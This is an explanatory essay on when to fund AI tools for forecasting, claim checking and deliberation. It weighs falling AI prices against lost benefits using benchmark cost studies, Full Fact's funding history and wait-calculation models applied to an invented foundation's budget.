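# When to build AI tools for collective reasoning: now, or when the capability is cheaper

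## The tools, their costs and the choice of when to build

Collective reasoning tools are AI applications that help groups of people find out what is true, argue about it and decide what to do. Examples include programs that estimate the probability of a future event and programs that pick out statements worth checking from the day's news. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society might prepare for advanced AI, calls work on such tools "AI for epistemics". Most of the tools run on a base model, meaning a general system such as Claude, GPT or Gemini that a large company has trained. Builders then add scaffolding, which is the set of prompts, searches and multi-step procedures that fit the model to one job.

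When to build the tools matters because they depend so heavily on base models, which improve every few months and write more and more software. A foundation, AI company or government that wants a good tool can pay for it today, or wait and probably pay less while people continue to make decisions without it.

### Four kinds of tool

Forecasting tools are the furthest along. In July 2026, Scott Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040 (*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Astral Codex Ten). The system split the research among several copies of its model and returned an estimate of 7% after five minutes, with 212 sources, at a cost of $8. A rival company's system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) said 5 to 10%, depending on how one read the question.

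Agreement on a question that resolves in 2040 doesn't prove much, and tournaments are better evidence. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 on a separate benchmark, though its comparison relies on extrapolating from human forecasts made in 2024.

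Of these tools, claim checkers have been in daily use the longest. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, makes software that finds statements that may need checking and spots repeats of claims already known to be false. Google News Initiative's *Scaling fact checking with Artificial Intelligence* calls these tasks claim detection and claim matching. According to Full Fact, more than 40 organisations in 30 countries use the tools every day, and the software processes about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday. Human fact checkers supply the knowledge of local politics. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes a more ambitious service that would attach helpful context to misleading content anywhere on the internet.

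Deliberation and negotiation often fail because there are many parties and little time, or because nobody wants to reveal their real limits first. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) proposes an AI system that could take in each side's private information in confidence, search a very large range of possible agreements and work out what different coalitions would think of each. Two AI companies that would both prefer a slower race, but can't safely say so to each other, might find terms this way. The article also warns that a small clique could use coordination tools to gain power at everyone else's expense.

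Tools for conceptual and philosophical questions are the least developed. In Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), Lukas Finnveden describes a modest example, in which a model receives a great deal of information about a person's views and looks for statements that cannot all be true, or for arguments that the person has judged by different standards. An ethics committee could use the same method on its past rulings. It is hard to tell whether such tools help, because philosophy has very little of what builders call ground truth, an independent check on an answer. A forecast can eventually be compared with an outcome, but no event settles whether a new distinction made a problem clearer or merely felt satisfying.

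### What a tool costs, and who pays

"The cost of a tool" lumps together several bills, which fall due at different times and move at different speeds.

| Component | What the money buys | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Training the general model underneath | Again with each new model, but AI companies pay it |
| Application development | Scaffolding, interface, testing | Mostly once, then upkeep |
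| Data and evaluation | Checked examples, access to records, tests of accuracy | Partly once; tests need repeating |
| Running cost | Computing for each use (the inference cost), hosting, support | For as long as the tool operates |
| Winning users | Training, partnerships, reputation | Heaviest at the start, then continuing |

Development time varies widely. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of studies by the forecasting platform Metaculus, covers a tournament in which some of the ten best bots took under 40 hours to build and others took more than four months of full-time work. Among all the builders who answered its survey, hours spent had almost no correlation with score (r = 0.08), although everyone who put in 80 hours or more won some prize money.

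Claim checking looks much more expensive. Google (2021) says its charitable arm gave Full Fact $2 million and seven full-time staff for up to six months. Full Fact's 2019 announcement describes a $2 million award shared with three other organisations over three years. These are probably the same grant. If so, the $2 million overstates the cash Full Fact received and leaves out the donated staff, coaching and cloud credits. Either way, the project took far more work than a hobbyist's 40 hours, probably in part because tournaments provide bot-builders with questions, a scoring system and an audience, all of which Full Fact had to find for itself.

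Much of that extra work concerns data. At a meeting of fact checkers covered by Poynter (2019), participants listed problems including messy television transcripts, poor tools for languages other than English, access to reliable official datasets, and the never-ending need to keep software up to date with political language. An undated list of grants on Full Fact's website shows £205,978 for its AI work, £154,131 for improving the structured data attached to fact checks, and £64,167 for AI tools for fact checkers in Africa. The data grant is about three quarters the size of the AI grant, though grants reflect what funders chose to give and are only a loose guide to what the work costs.

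Evaluation also has to be repeated. ForecastBench needs a new round of human forecasts because the old ones are out of date, and the Forecasting Research Institute planned one for autumn 2026. Full Fact is building a public benchmark of leading AI models that outsiders can audit (*A benchmark for AI to build trust*).

An AI forecasting bot can cost little per use, but someone has to keep maintaining it. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the top fifteen prize-winners in the Metaculus tournament spent about $1.40 a question, against $0.50 in the bottom half. If a bot's owner never updates its model, the bot slowly loses accuracy as the model's knowledge goes out of date.

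Running an AI tool as a public service is expensive every year. *Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss of £1m* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the charity received £443,482 towards its AI software in 2024, out of a total income of £2.9 million, through a foundation that Google supports. In October 2025, Full Fact (2025) announced that Google had ended its support, which had been worth over £1 million the year before. A funder who pays only to build a tool therefore leaves it dependent on later funders.

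Finally, reaching users costs money even when the product is free. Full Fact's tools are free for fact checkers, according to Google News Initiative. The charity introduced its software to 25 Arabic-speaking organisations, and many of them began monitoring events live for the first time. A free tool brings in no sales to cover the cost of such introductions.

### How the argument about timing began

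Finnveden's *Project ideas*, an early Forethought list of things to do in this area, included the case for waiting in January 2024. It covered hard questions that advanced AI will raise, such as how likely AI systems are to escape human control and how people should treat digital minds. Finnveden conceded that one of the best arguments against working on those questions now is that "AI can help us solve them later". But he answered that nobody knows whether AI will become good at analysing such problems before or after it becomes able to cause them, so he proposed speeding up the analysis. He also thought that early movers might have a lasting effect, partly because a reputation takes years to build and partly because people will more readily agree to trust a method before they know whose side it will take.

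His reply raises another problem, because if later AI can answer the questions more cheaply, it can presumably build the question-answering tools more cheaply too. Finnveden addressed this in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, August 2024). He expected that much of the work that improves the tools in the short run would not matter after a couple of years. One reason is what AI researchers call the bitter lesson, that methods that build in human know-how tend to lose to general methods that use more computing power. The other is that companies with far more money have their own reasons to solve many of the same problems. He advised against building what others will build better and favoured work that lasts, such as having AI write and resolve large numbers of forecasting questions. He acknowledged that short-lived projects leave behind skilled people, and demonstrations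 that might win over decision-makers.

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt were more favourable to building early in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, which Forethought published in March 2025. They accepted that the market will supply most valuable applications soon after these become feasible, but argued that deliberate effort can bring some of them forward, and that during rapid progress even a small gain in time could put a protective capability in place before the danger it protects against. They guessed that around 30% of the people working to reduce existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) should focus on such applications. But they also said that some current work will soon be obsolete, and that people who can realistically wait and have a job done cheaply later are free to do something else first.

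In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, published by Forethought in April 2026, Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden argue that it may be crucial to invest seriously in these tools "rather than wait until such time as they are trivially cheap". They expect AI to take over a growing share of research and development, until anyone with enough computing power can quickly turn it into a strong tool. Other things, such as public trust, would then become scarce. If many capabilities arrive in a rush, their order could matter a great deal, and a tool that becomes nearly free a year after the important decisions comes too late to inform them. They also worry about trust lock-in, where people come to rely on a mediocre early tool and then stay with it.

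That claim is narrower than "build everything now", because a funder could come in at any point in the long stretch between today's prices and trivially cheap ones. For the present, Forethought's article mostly recommends preparation: gathering human judgements as training data, interesting rich backers and making tools open to audit. It recommends getting early versions into use mainly where adoption is the bottleneck.

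The case for waiting starts from the same facts. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, notes that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) measures the trend on standard benchmarks. A funder with a fixed budget who waits can therefore buy a better tool, several tools, or the same tool with money left over for another cause. This reasoning is known in science fiction as the wait calculation. In the standard example, a starship that leaves later with better engines overtakes the one that left first. In the GPT-4 era, One Useful Thing's *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation* recommended the same reasoning to anyone about to start a novel or a large software project.

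Waiting also lets people learn more before they make a costly and irreversible decision, a benefit economists call the option value of waiting. Google made its award to Full Fact and its partners in 2019, before the general chatbots that a builder would start from today existed, so nobody drawing up that budget could have planned around them. But fact checkers used the resulting tools while monitoring 12 national elections through 2024, and a funder who had waited for better models would have missed at least some of those elections.

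The best evidence for waiting comes from forecasting. *AI forecasting in 2026* found that the choice of base model made more difference than anything else in the first four quarters of Metaculus's bot tournaments, and that simple bots on the best models finished in the top five. Wilson reports that the professionals led the bot team by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, so nearly all of their lead disappeared in little more than a year. If a foundation had paid for elaborate scaffolding in 2024, the next models would have given everyone much of the same advantage. But forecasting is a favourable case. Events show which forecasts were right, and good forecasts are worth money to traders, so companies build the tools without charitable funding. Claim checking doesn't have either advantage to the same degree.

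Both camps expect prices to fall, but they disagree about how much of a tool's total cost will fall with them and how much people lose in the meantime.

### An invented example: the foundation's $2 million

Suppose a foundation is considering a public claim-checking service. Anyone could paste in a claim from a speech or a post and get back a verdict, the evidence behind it and an estimate of how likely the verdict is to be correct. The foundation and all its figures are invented, although the total happens to match Google's 2019 award.

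The service would cost $2 million to build. Of this, $0.8 million is for compute and for engineering that AI agents could increasingly do, such as the search system, the interface and the automated tests. The other $1.2 million is for editors who decide what counts as "misleading", a large set of claims with carefully checked answers, licences for news archives, and months of persuading newsrooms and libraries to try the service. The budget excludes the base model, which an AI company has already paid to train, and the yearly cost of running the service after launch.

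The foundation could commit the whole sum now, hold the money for a year or two, or pay for a pilot, a small version whose main purpose is to teach the foundation something before it commits. The $0.8 million should shrink as models improve. Editors' salaries and the time it takes a cautious newsroom to trust a newcomer probably won't shrink nearly as fast, if at all.

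## Estimate how fast the cost will fall

How much the foundation's $0.8 million cost falls depends on what it buys next year. Computing for a service as good as today's will get much cheaper, but the foundation's bill may rise if it runs the newest model instead.

The fixed-capability price, which is the lowest price for a given level of performance at a given time, has been falling several-fold a year. Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model has risen, because each new best model tends to be larger or to generate far more reasoning before it answers.

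Suppose the claim-checking service handles a million claims a year at 20 cents each, or $200,000. If the fixed-capability price falls five-fold in a year, the same quality of checking will then cost $40,000 annually. If the staff instead switch to a new model that costs three times as much per claim, they will pay $600,000. Both changes are within the ranges researchers have measured, so a forecast of "AI costs" is of little use unless the forecaster specifies whether quality stays the same.

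### What the benchmark data show

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT measured both trends in *The Price of Progress*, a preprint from November 2025 that they revised in March 2026. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. The researchers gathered the lowest token prices on offer for each model between April 2024 and November 2025 from archived copies of a price-tracking site. A public database gave the number of tokens each model had used on several standard tests, and multiplying tokens by price gave the cost of putting a model through a whole test. They then fitted this equation to the results for each test:

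$$\log(\text{price}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{logit}(\text{score}) + \beta_2 t + \varepsilon$$

Here t is the date in years and ε is the error term. The logit of a score is ln(score / (1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 100%, where each additional point is harder to gain. β₂ is the yearly trend in price among models with equal scores, so the price of a given score falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year. The main results cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, since cost-conscious buyers would ignore the others.

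| Test | Times cheaper per year | 90% interval | Prices in the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions) | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| AIME (contest mathematics) | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32.2 | 13 |

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The intervals are wide, and the one for software repairs includes no fall at all. That is a problem because coding is the test closest to building a tool. When they included every model on the market, the estimate for science questions dropped to a factor of 3.8 a year.

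The rate also depends heavily on how good the model has to be. In the highest band of GPQA-Diamond scores, prices fell 31-fold a year, and in the lowest band only 1.7-fold. One possible reason is distillation, or training a small model to imitate a large one's output, which quickly makes a new ability cheaper. Picking out sentences that contain a checkable claim is probably an old ability, so the foundation can expect modest savings on that step. Weighing contradictory sources and attaching a sensible probability to the verdict is harder, and its price will probably fall much further.

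The study also splits the decline into causes. Hardware of a given performance gets about 30% cheaper each year, which accounts for a factor of 1.4. Anyone may download and run open-weight models, so their sellers can add little markup, and their prices should track technical progress fairly closely. Those prices fell about 4.6-fold a year on both science and mathematics. Dividing by 1.4 leaves roughly 3-fold from algorithms, meaning better training methods and more efficient models. The rest of the decline among all models comes from stiffer competition, which adds a factor of about 2.5 on mathematics but very little on science, where prices fell 5.3-fold a year for all models and 4.6-fold for open-weight ones.

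Meanwhile, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, depending on the test. In the paper's hypothetical example, inference becomes 10 times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, so the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one. On GPQA-Diamond, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending.

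Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, had published much faster declines in 2025, ranging from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with 40-fold for matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions. One reason for the gap is that Epoch compared prices per token. Reasoning models may have a low price per token and still be expensive to use because they generate so many tokens, so the price per token falls faster than the cost of finishing a task. Epoch also had far fewer models for each estimate, and the 900-fold figure seems to rest on only four. Between May and December 2024, the price of matching GPT-4o on the science questions fell from $7.50 to $0.12 per million tokens, and a curve through those points, extended from seven months to a full year, gives nearly 900-fold.

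Gundlach and colleagues offer another explanation: Epoch's data include the technology's earliest years, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. This is less convincing because Epoch's fastest drops came in the most recent year of its data. Epoch AI itself doubted that prices would keep falling that fast. A 5-fold to 10-fold drop is a much safer starting point for planning.

### Whether high running costs last

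The abilities worth having might still stay expensive to use. Companies now improve their models with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems and training rewards the attempts that succeed. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Toby Ord argued that RL helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of much longer reasoning, about 30 times longer in one of his examples. A company trains a model once and spreads the cost over all its users, but long reasoning costs money at every use.

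Ord supported this with OpenAI's published charts. On a mathematics test, using 100 times more computing to answer the questions raised scores from about 20% to 80%. The same gain from reinforcement learning would take about 10,000 times more training. He thought that companies had nearly used up the cheap part of that training, which would leave longer thinking as the main way to get better answers.

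In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord estimated the hourly cost of AI agents from a chart by METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. At their most economical, the agents cost between 40 cents and $40 for work that takes a person an hour, compared with $120 for a software engineer. At the limit of what OpenAI's o3 could do, the cost reached $350 an hour, and o3 still failed half the time. Ord concluded that new abilities may arrive at impractical prices, leaving users to wait until they become affordable. His hourly figures are probably too high, because the budgets in the chart had to cover some very long tasks and he divided them by a shorter task length. He also noted that the prices for OpenAI's models seemed to be estimates based on an older model.

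Jean-Stanislas Denain replied to Ord in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). He accepted that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely through longer output, but he doubted that the added inference cost would last. Ord had compared models that were each state of the art on release, which cannot show how cheap the same ability becomes later.

Denain's example was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about 3-fold over eight months, or a little over 5-fold a year. Denain put the general trend at very roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when an AI system can first do it would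 cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

He warned that models below a certain size may not be able to act as capable general agents, however well they are trained. He also warned that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do especially well on benchmarks, so the measured fall in cost may overstate the real one.

That last warning matters a great deal for claim checking. A local politician's half-sentence about hospital waiting times is very different from a benchmark question, and a cheap model that matches last year's best one on science problems could easily do worse on it. The foundation can find out by testing cheap models on its own claims. On the larger disagreement, Denain has the better case for anyone who can keep the same performance standard from year to year. Ord's warning applies to a service that promises its users the best model on the market, because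 it would pay the frontier price every year and Denain's reply gives no reason to expect that price to fall.

### What the 2026 price cuts add

Token prices dropped sharply in 2026. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports what American businesses pay, using data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform. The average fell 41%, from $1.15 per million tokens in March to $0.68 in September. A broader measure, Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*, peaked at $2.07 in late May, according to *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026), and was $0.65 on 21 November.

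The chips that run the models became more expensive to rent in the same year. *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in November alone, rents for three common Nvidia chips rose by 4.4%, 6.7% and 10.9%, while the average price of model use fell by 39%. Phillips (2026) infers in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that providing AI already costs companies more than they can charge for it, and that the gap is growing.

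A forecast shouldn't use the 41% directly, because this kind of average can fall even when no price has changed. For example, customers who buy half their tokens from a $2.00 model and half from a $0.20 model pay $1.10 on average. If they start buying three quarters of their tokens from the cheaper model, the average falls to $0.65, which is also a 41% drop.

Some of that happened in 2026. Frontier models' share of usage on Ramp's platform fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. Long agent sessions also lowered the average price, because they reread the same stored text many times and providers charge much less for that. Some prices did fall, including an 80% cut to the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

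The shift to cheaper models still matters to tool builders because it suggests that many businesses were paying for more capability than they needed. Martindale (2026), in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*, puts mid-tier models at 90% of the best models' capability for one sixth of the cost. But switching to them cuts a builder's costs only once.

Price wars have a similar limit, because they lower prices by reducing the provider's margin. A company that charges twice its costs can halve its price, but any further cut means selling at a loss. It may also raise prices again once a rival drops out or investors lose patience. A technical improvement lowers the provider's cost of answering a question, so the saving remains when competition eases, and next year's improvement compounds it.

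Margins on some models have been very large. Du (2026) notes in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model entered the market in early 2025 at $0.55 per million input tokens, when OpenAI's o1 cost $15. Du takes this gap as a sign of market power, and dates the shift from technology-driven to competition-driven price declines to May 2024.

Prices appear to fall much more slowly in Du's estimates than in the others, with a half-life of 1.10 years for economy models, 1.55 years for the middle tier, and no clear decline for flagships. Even economy prices fall less than 2-fold a year. But these are list prices for a class of model, and the models in each class kept improving, so customers were also getting more for their money. The fits are loose too, and Du sorts models into tiers partly by price, so a flagship that becomes cheap drops out of the flagship data.

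A sensible forecast therefore compounds the technical part of the decline and assumes that discounts from this year's price war may not last. The technical part can continue while chip rents rise. If rent goes up by 10% but better software gets three times as many tokens out of each chip, a token costs 63% less to produce. But with rents rising, hardware no longer contributes to the decline. Until rents fall again, a cautious planner would count on the 3-fold reduction from algorithms and leave out the 1.4-fold reduction from hardware.

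### How much of the building agents can do

Most of the foundation's $0.8 million pays for engineering, and token prices are a poor guide to how fast that cost will fall. The best recent evidence is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers the company's own agents. It estimates that in October they completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

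*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models. Building a claim-checking website is more routine than either, so agents might do better at it, although a small charity's staff might not know how to use them as well as OpenAI's staff do.

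These numbers give a rough estimate of how fast the need for human engineering labour is falling. If agents did 23% of the work in March and 46% in October, the share left to people fell from 77% to 54%. That is a 1.4-fold reduction in seven months, or about 1.8-fold over a year at the same rate. The true saving is smaller because people must check the agents' work and fix the failures.

The agents also cost money. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users reached $23,000. Over 220 working days, the median rate comes to $528,000, so one person's usage would take up most of the foundation's engineering budget. Ordinary businesses spend far less. The most AI-intensive 1% of firms in Ramp's data pay about $7,200 per employee per month, or $86,000 a year. Engineers usually want the newest agents, so this part of the budget is likely to follow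 the frontier price.

Few of these savings apply to the $1.2 million for editors, checked data, licences and attracting users. Better models give owners of news archives no reason to charge less. AI could save editors some time by drafting verdicts for them to correct, but a foundation that wants to know how far to trust the AI needs people to produce at least some of the checked answers without its help.

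The computing cost of testing may not fall along with other costs. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark has stayed level or risen, because people want to test the newest models, which produce more text. One pass through SWE-bench Verified now costs thousands of dollars for some models. A service that retests itself whenever a new model comes out should budget for testing at frontier prices.

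### Split the budget by rate of decline

A single rate for the whole tool will nearly always mislead. It takes an afternoon to do better.

1. Fix the standard the tool must meet, preferably as a test on its own material, such as agreement with senior editors on 500 claims. Nobody can look up a fixed-capability price without one.
2. Sort the budget by what drives each price. Computing at the fixed standard, computing on the newest models, engineering, and people or permissions all belong on separate lines.
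3. Give each line a slow, a central and a fast rate of decline. Use 1 for anything that will stay level, and a number below 1 for anything that will get more expensive.
4. Divide each line by its rate once for every year ahead, then add up the results. A line that costs c today and gets r times cheaper each year will cost c / rᵗ after t years.
5. Run the test again every six months on the cheapest models that might pass it, and replace the assumed rates with the measured ones.

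For the invented foundation, suppose that $200,000 of the $800,000 is for computing at a fixed standard and $600,000 is for engineering, including the cost of the agents. The slow rate for computing comes from the lowest GPQA-Diamond band, and the fast rate comes from the top of the 5-to-10 range. The central rate for engineering is somewhat below the 1.8 that OpenAI's figures imply, to allow for checking and the cost of the agents. The slow and fast rates for engineering are guesses.

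| Budget line | Today | Times cheaper per year (slow / central / fast) | After one year, central | After two years, central |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing at a fixed standard | $200,000 | 1.7 / 5 / 10 | $40,000 | $8,000 |
| Engineering | $600,000 | 1.2 / 1.5 / 3 | $400,000 | $267,000 |
| Editors, checked data, licences, winning users | $1,200,000 | 1 / 1 / 1 | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Total | $2,000,000 | | $1,640,000 | $1,475,000 |

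The total after one year is about $1.82 million with the slow rates and $1.42 million with the fast rates. A foundation that applied the 5-fold figure to its whole budget would expect to pay $400,000, about a quarter of the central estimate. Whether computing gets 5 or 10 times cheaper changes the total for this tool by only $20,000. It would be far more useful to find out how much of the $1.2 million has to stay level, which the foundation could begin to do through a pilot with two editors and one newsroom.

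## Calculate whether waiting pays

Falling costs alone aren't enough for the foundation to decide when to start. It also needs to know how much the people who would have used its claim checker would lose from a month of delay, and whether it might learn something in the meantime that would change the decision. The simplest case to begin with is a job where only the finish date matters.

### A computation with a finishing date

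In December 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, showed that a long enough calculation finishes sooner if the researchers put off starting it. They assumed that the computing power a given sum can buy doubles every 18 months (a version of Moore's law), and that the researchers buy one computer and keep it until the job is done. If a job would take T months on today's machine and they wait s months before buying, then

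$$\text{finishing time} = s + T e^{-ks}$$

For something that gets r times cheaper each year, the rate of improvement, k, is the natural logarithm of r. Getting five times cheaper each year gives k = 1.61 a year. Doubling every 18 months gives k = 0.46 a year, or 0.0385 a month.

Each month of waiting adds a month to s and, at first, takes about kT months off the computation. So waiting helps only if kT is greater than 1, meaning T is longer than 1/k, or 26 months. For a longer job, the best delay is (1/k) × ln(kT). The computers on sale by then can do the whole job in 26 months.

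The gains from waiting are modest. Gottbrath and colleagues give the example of a job that would take 41.2 months if started at once. If the researchers wait a year and then buy a new machine, they finish after 38 months, including the wait, which is 3.25 months sooner. With a 40-month job, they can wait two years, compute for 16 months, and finish at about the same time as if they had started at once.

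Frenkel (2012), in *Simulations*, found the same threshold by imagining a race between two research groups, one that starts immediately and one that waits for a faster computer. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, worked out the starship version, called the wait calculation, for a voyage to Barnard's Star. The best time to leave is when the wait plus the travel time is shortest. The earliest possible arrival was about 712 years after 2006 if speed grew by 1.4% a year, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017).

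AI prices have fallen much faster than Moore's law. *The Price of Progress* reports a 5-fold to 10-fold fall each year, which makes 1/k only 7.5 to 5.2 months. Suppose the foundation wants to check every factual claim in an archive of old parliamentary debates, and the job would take 12 months at today's prices. If prices fall fivefold a year, it should wait three and a half months before starting, and it will finish 11 months from now. If they fall tenfold, it should wait a little over four months and will finish nine and a half months from now.

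But those numbers hold only if the foundation keeps paying the price from the day it starts. Frenkel called the equivalent assumption about computers somewhat unrealistic, and it is even less realistic for anyone who pays for AI by the token. If the foundation has a fixed monthly allowance that it can't carry over, it should start now. Each month's allowance will buy more than the last, and if prices fall fivefold a year, it will finish the 12-month job in about seven months. If it can save the allowance and run the whole archive at once, it will finish even sooner by saving for five and a half months and then spending everything.

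*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) applies the wait calculation to training AI models and points out the same problem with renting. A developer that rents its chips has a reason to wait until just before the deadline and then use a very large number of them briefly. For a developer that buys its chips and has a fixed deadline, the best length for a training run is 1/k. This is about 3.6 years if k is 0.281 a year, the figure for hardware alone, and 1.2 years if better algorithms are included. Epoch AI later updated the estimate to 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

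Developers don't seem to plan this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* examines 95 past runs and reports that the average run used a chip model released 2.54 years earlier, which gave about half the computing per dollar of the best one available. One reason is that new chips appear only every year or two, so a developer who delays by three months will usually end up with the same chips. AI prices also change in steps, so a tool builder gains nothing by waiting through a quarter with no new model or price cut.

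A commenter from Epoch AI defended the calculation as an upper limit on training time, but said developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. The finishing-time formula doesn't include those losses.

### A tool that helps people every month

A claim checker helps people for as long as it runs, whereas a calculation or a starship's trip to Barnard's Star is useless until it is finished. If the foundation waits until October to launch, users lose the help they would have had in the spring.

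Let b be the yearly benefit to users after subtracting the running costs. Split the cost of building into V, the part that gets cheaper, and F, the part that stays the same. If the foundation waits s years, its total loss, counting both the money it spends and the benefits its users miss, is

$$\text{loss} = bs + Ve^{-ks} + F$$

Waiting a little longer loses b per year in benefits and saves kV per year in building costs, where V is the falling part of the cost at that moment. So the foundation should wait only while kV is greater than b. F doesn't affect the decision because, leaving interest aside for now, the foundation pays it either way.

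Suppose that the service is worth $1 million a year to its users, and that all $2 million of the cost falls fivefold a year. In the first month of waiting, the cost drops by about $251,000, while users lose $83,000 of value. The cost drops by $86,000 in the ninth month, which is still more than users lose, but by only $75,000 in the tenth. The foundation should therefore stop waiting after about nine months.

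If only the $0.8 million for computing and engineering gets cheaper, the best delay is about two months, which leaves the foundation and its users $22,000 better off. That gain is about 1% of the budget and far smaller than the error in any of the inputs. If the service is worth $4 million a year, the foundation shouldn't wait at all, even if the whole cost is falling.

| Falling part of the cost | Yearly benefit (b) | Yearly saving at the start (kV) | Best delay | Net gain from the delay |
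|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million, fivefold a year | $1 million | $3.22 million | 8.7 months | $652,000 |
| $0.8 million, fivefold a year | $1 million | $1.29 million | 1.9 months | $22,000 |
| $2 million, fivefold a year | $4 million | $3.22 million | None | None |
| $0.2 million fivefold, $0.6 million 1.5-fold | $1 million | $0.57 million | None | None |

The last row uses the central forecast for the invented budget. When costs fall at different rates, the foundation can calculate kV for each budget line and add the results. Computing contributes $322,000 a year and engineering $243,000. The total of $565,000 is well below the $1 million that users would miss, so the foundation should build now. Even with the fast rates for both lines, which raise the total to $1.12 million, the best delay is under a month.

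Applying the fivefold figure to the whole budget would be a mistake. The foundation would wait almost nine months, and its users would miss $726,000 in benefits over that time. If costs followed the central forecast, the foundation would save only $291,000.

Dividing the loss by b gives the formula for the finishing time of a long calculation, plus a constant, with V/b in place of T. V/b is how long the tool must run before its benefits repay the part of the cost that falls over time. If that part falls fivefold each year, waiting pays only when V/b is longer than 7.5 months.

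*A Simple GDP-based Model for Public Investments at Risk* (Lapeyre and Quinet, 2017) gives a more general version for public works. When the future is certain, a government should build once the yearly benefit divided by the cost reaches the discount rate minus the growth rate of the cost. The discount rate measures how much less a benefit counts for each year it is delayed. At a 5% discount rate, a road whose cost stays level should be built once the first year's benefits reach 5% of the cost. When the cost is falling, its growth rate is negative, so subtracting it raises the required benefit. If the cost were falling fivefold a year, at the same discount rate, the first year's benefits would have to reach 166% of the cost.

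Interest therefore makes waiting slightly more attractive, and it applies to the fixed part of the cost too. At 5%, keeping $2 million for a year earns $100,000, which raises the foundation's break-even benefit from $565,000 to $665,000 a year. Waiting still doesn't pay if the service is worth $1 million a year.

The rule only compares starting now with starting a little later, so the foundation must check separately that the service is worth building. If a company is sure to give away an equally good service in 18 months, a checker launched today will cost $2 million and produce $1.5 million of benefits. The foundation shouldn't build it, even though b is greater than kV.

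The rule also treats every month of delay as a month of benefits lost permanently. That is right if the service will run indefinitely, or until something better replaces it on a date the foundation can't affect. If the service would last three years no matter when it started, a delay would only postpone the benefits, and waiting would look much better.

### Why cheaper running costs are a reason to start small

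Starting a service early adds only the running costs for the extra months, which are already subtracted in b. A service that starts this year will cost the same to run next year as one that starts next year. Adding several years of running costs to the price of a tool, and expecting the whole sum to fall, therefore overstates the savings from waiting.

Falling running costs affect how much the tool should be used. Suppose the example service could also check five million social media posts a year, and each of these checks is worth 10 cents. At today's price of 20 cents a check, the extra work would cost $1 million and produce $500,000 of benefits. A year later, at 4 cents a check, it would cost $200,000 and produce the same benefits.

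If the price keeps falling fivefold a year, it will reach 10 cents in about five months. The foundation should hold off on the posts until then, but that is no reason to delay the original service, which can launch with the most valuable claims and add less valuable ones as the price falls.

Tools that only work at a large scale are an exception. A service that attaches notes to misleading posts might be of little use if it covers one post in a hundred, because readers would assume that posts without notes are accurate. Launching such a tool means taking on a large running bill, so b may be negative until prices fall.

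### When waiting might bring news

So far, we have assumed the foundation knows exactly what the tool will cost and how much good it will do. If it doesn't, waiting may also save it from building something that turns out to be a waste.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) explains this with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with even odds. At 10% interest, the expected sales are worth $1,100 today, so building now gains $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386 today, even though the firm gives up the first year's sale. The extra $86 is the option value of waiting, which exists because the firm avoids paying $800 for a factory that turns out to be worth $550.

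That value exists only because the firm can't get its money back and the news could change its decision. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, since the sales lost by waiting would outweigh the benefit of learning more.

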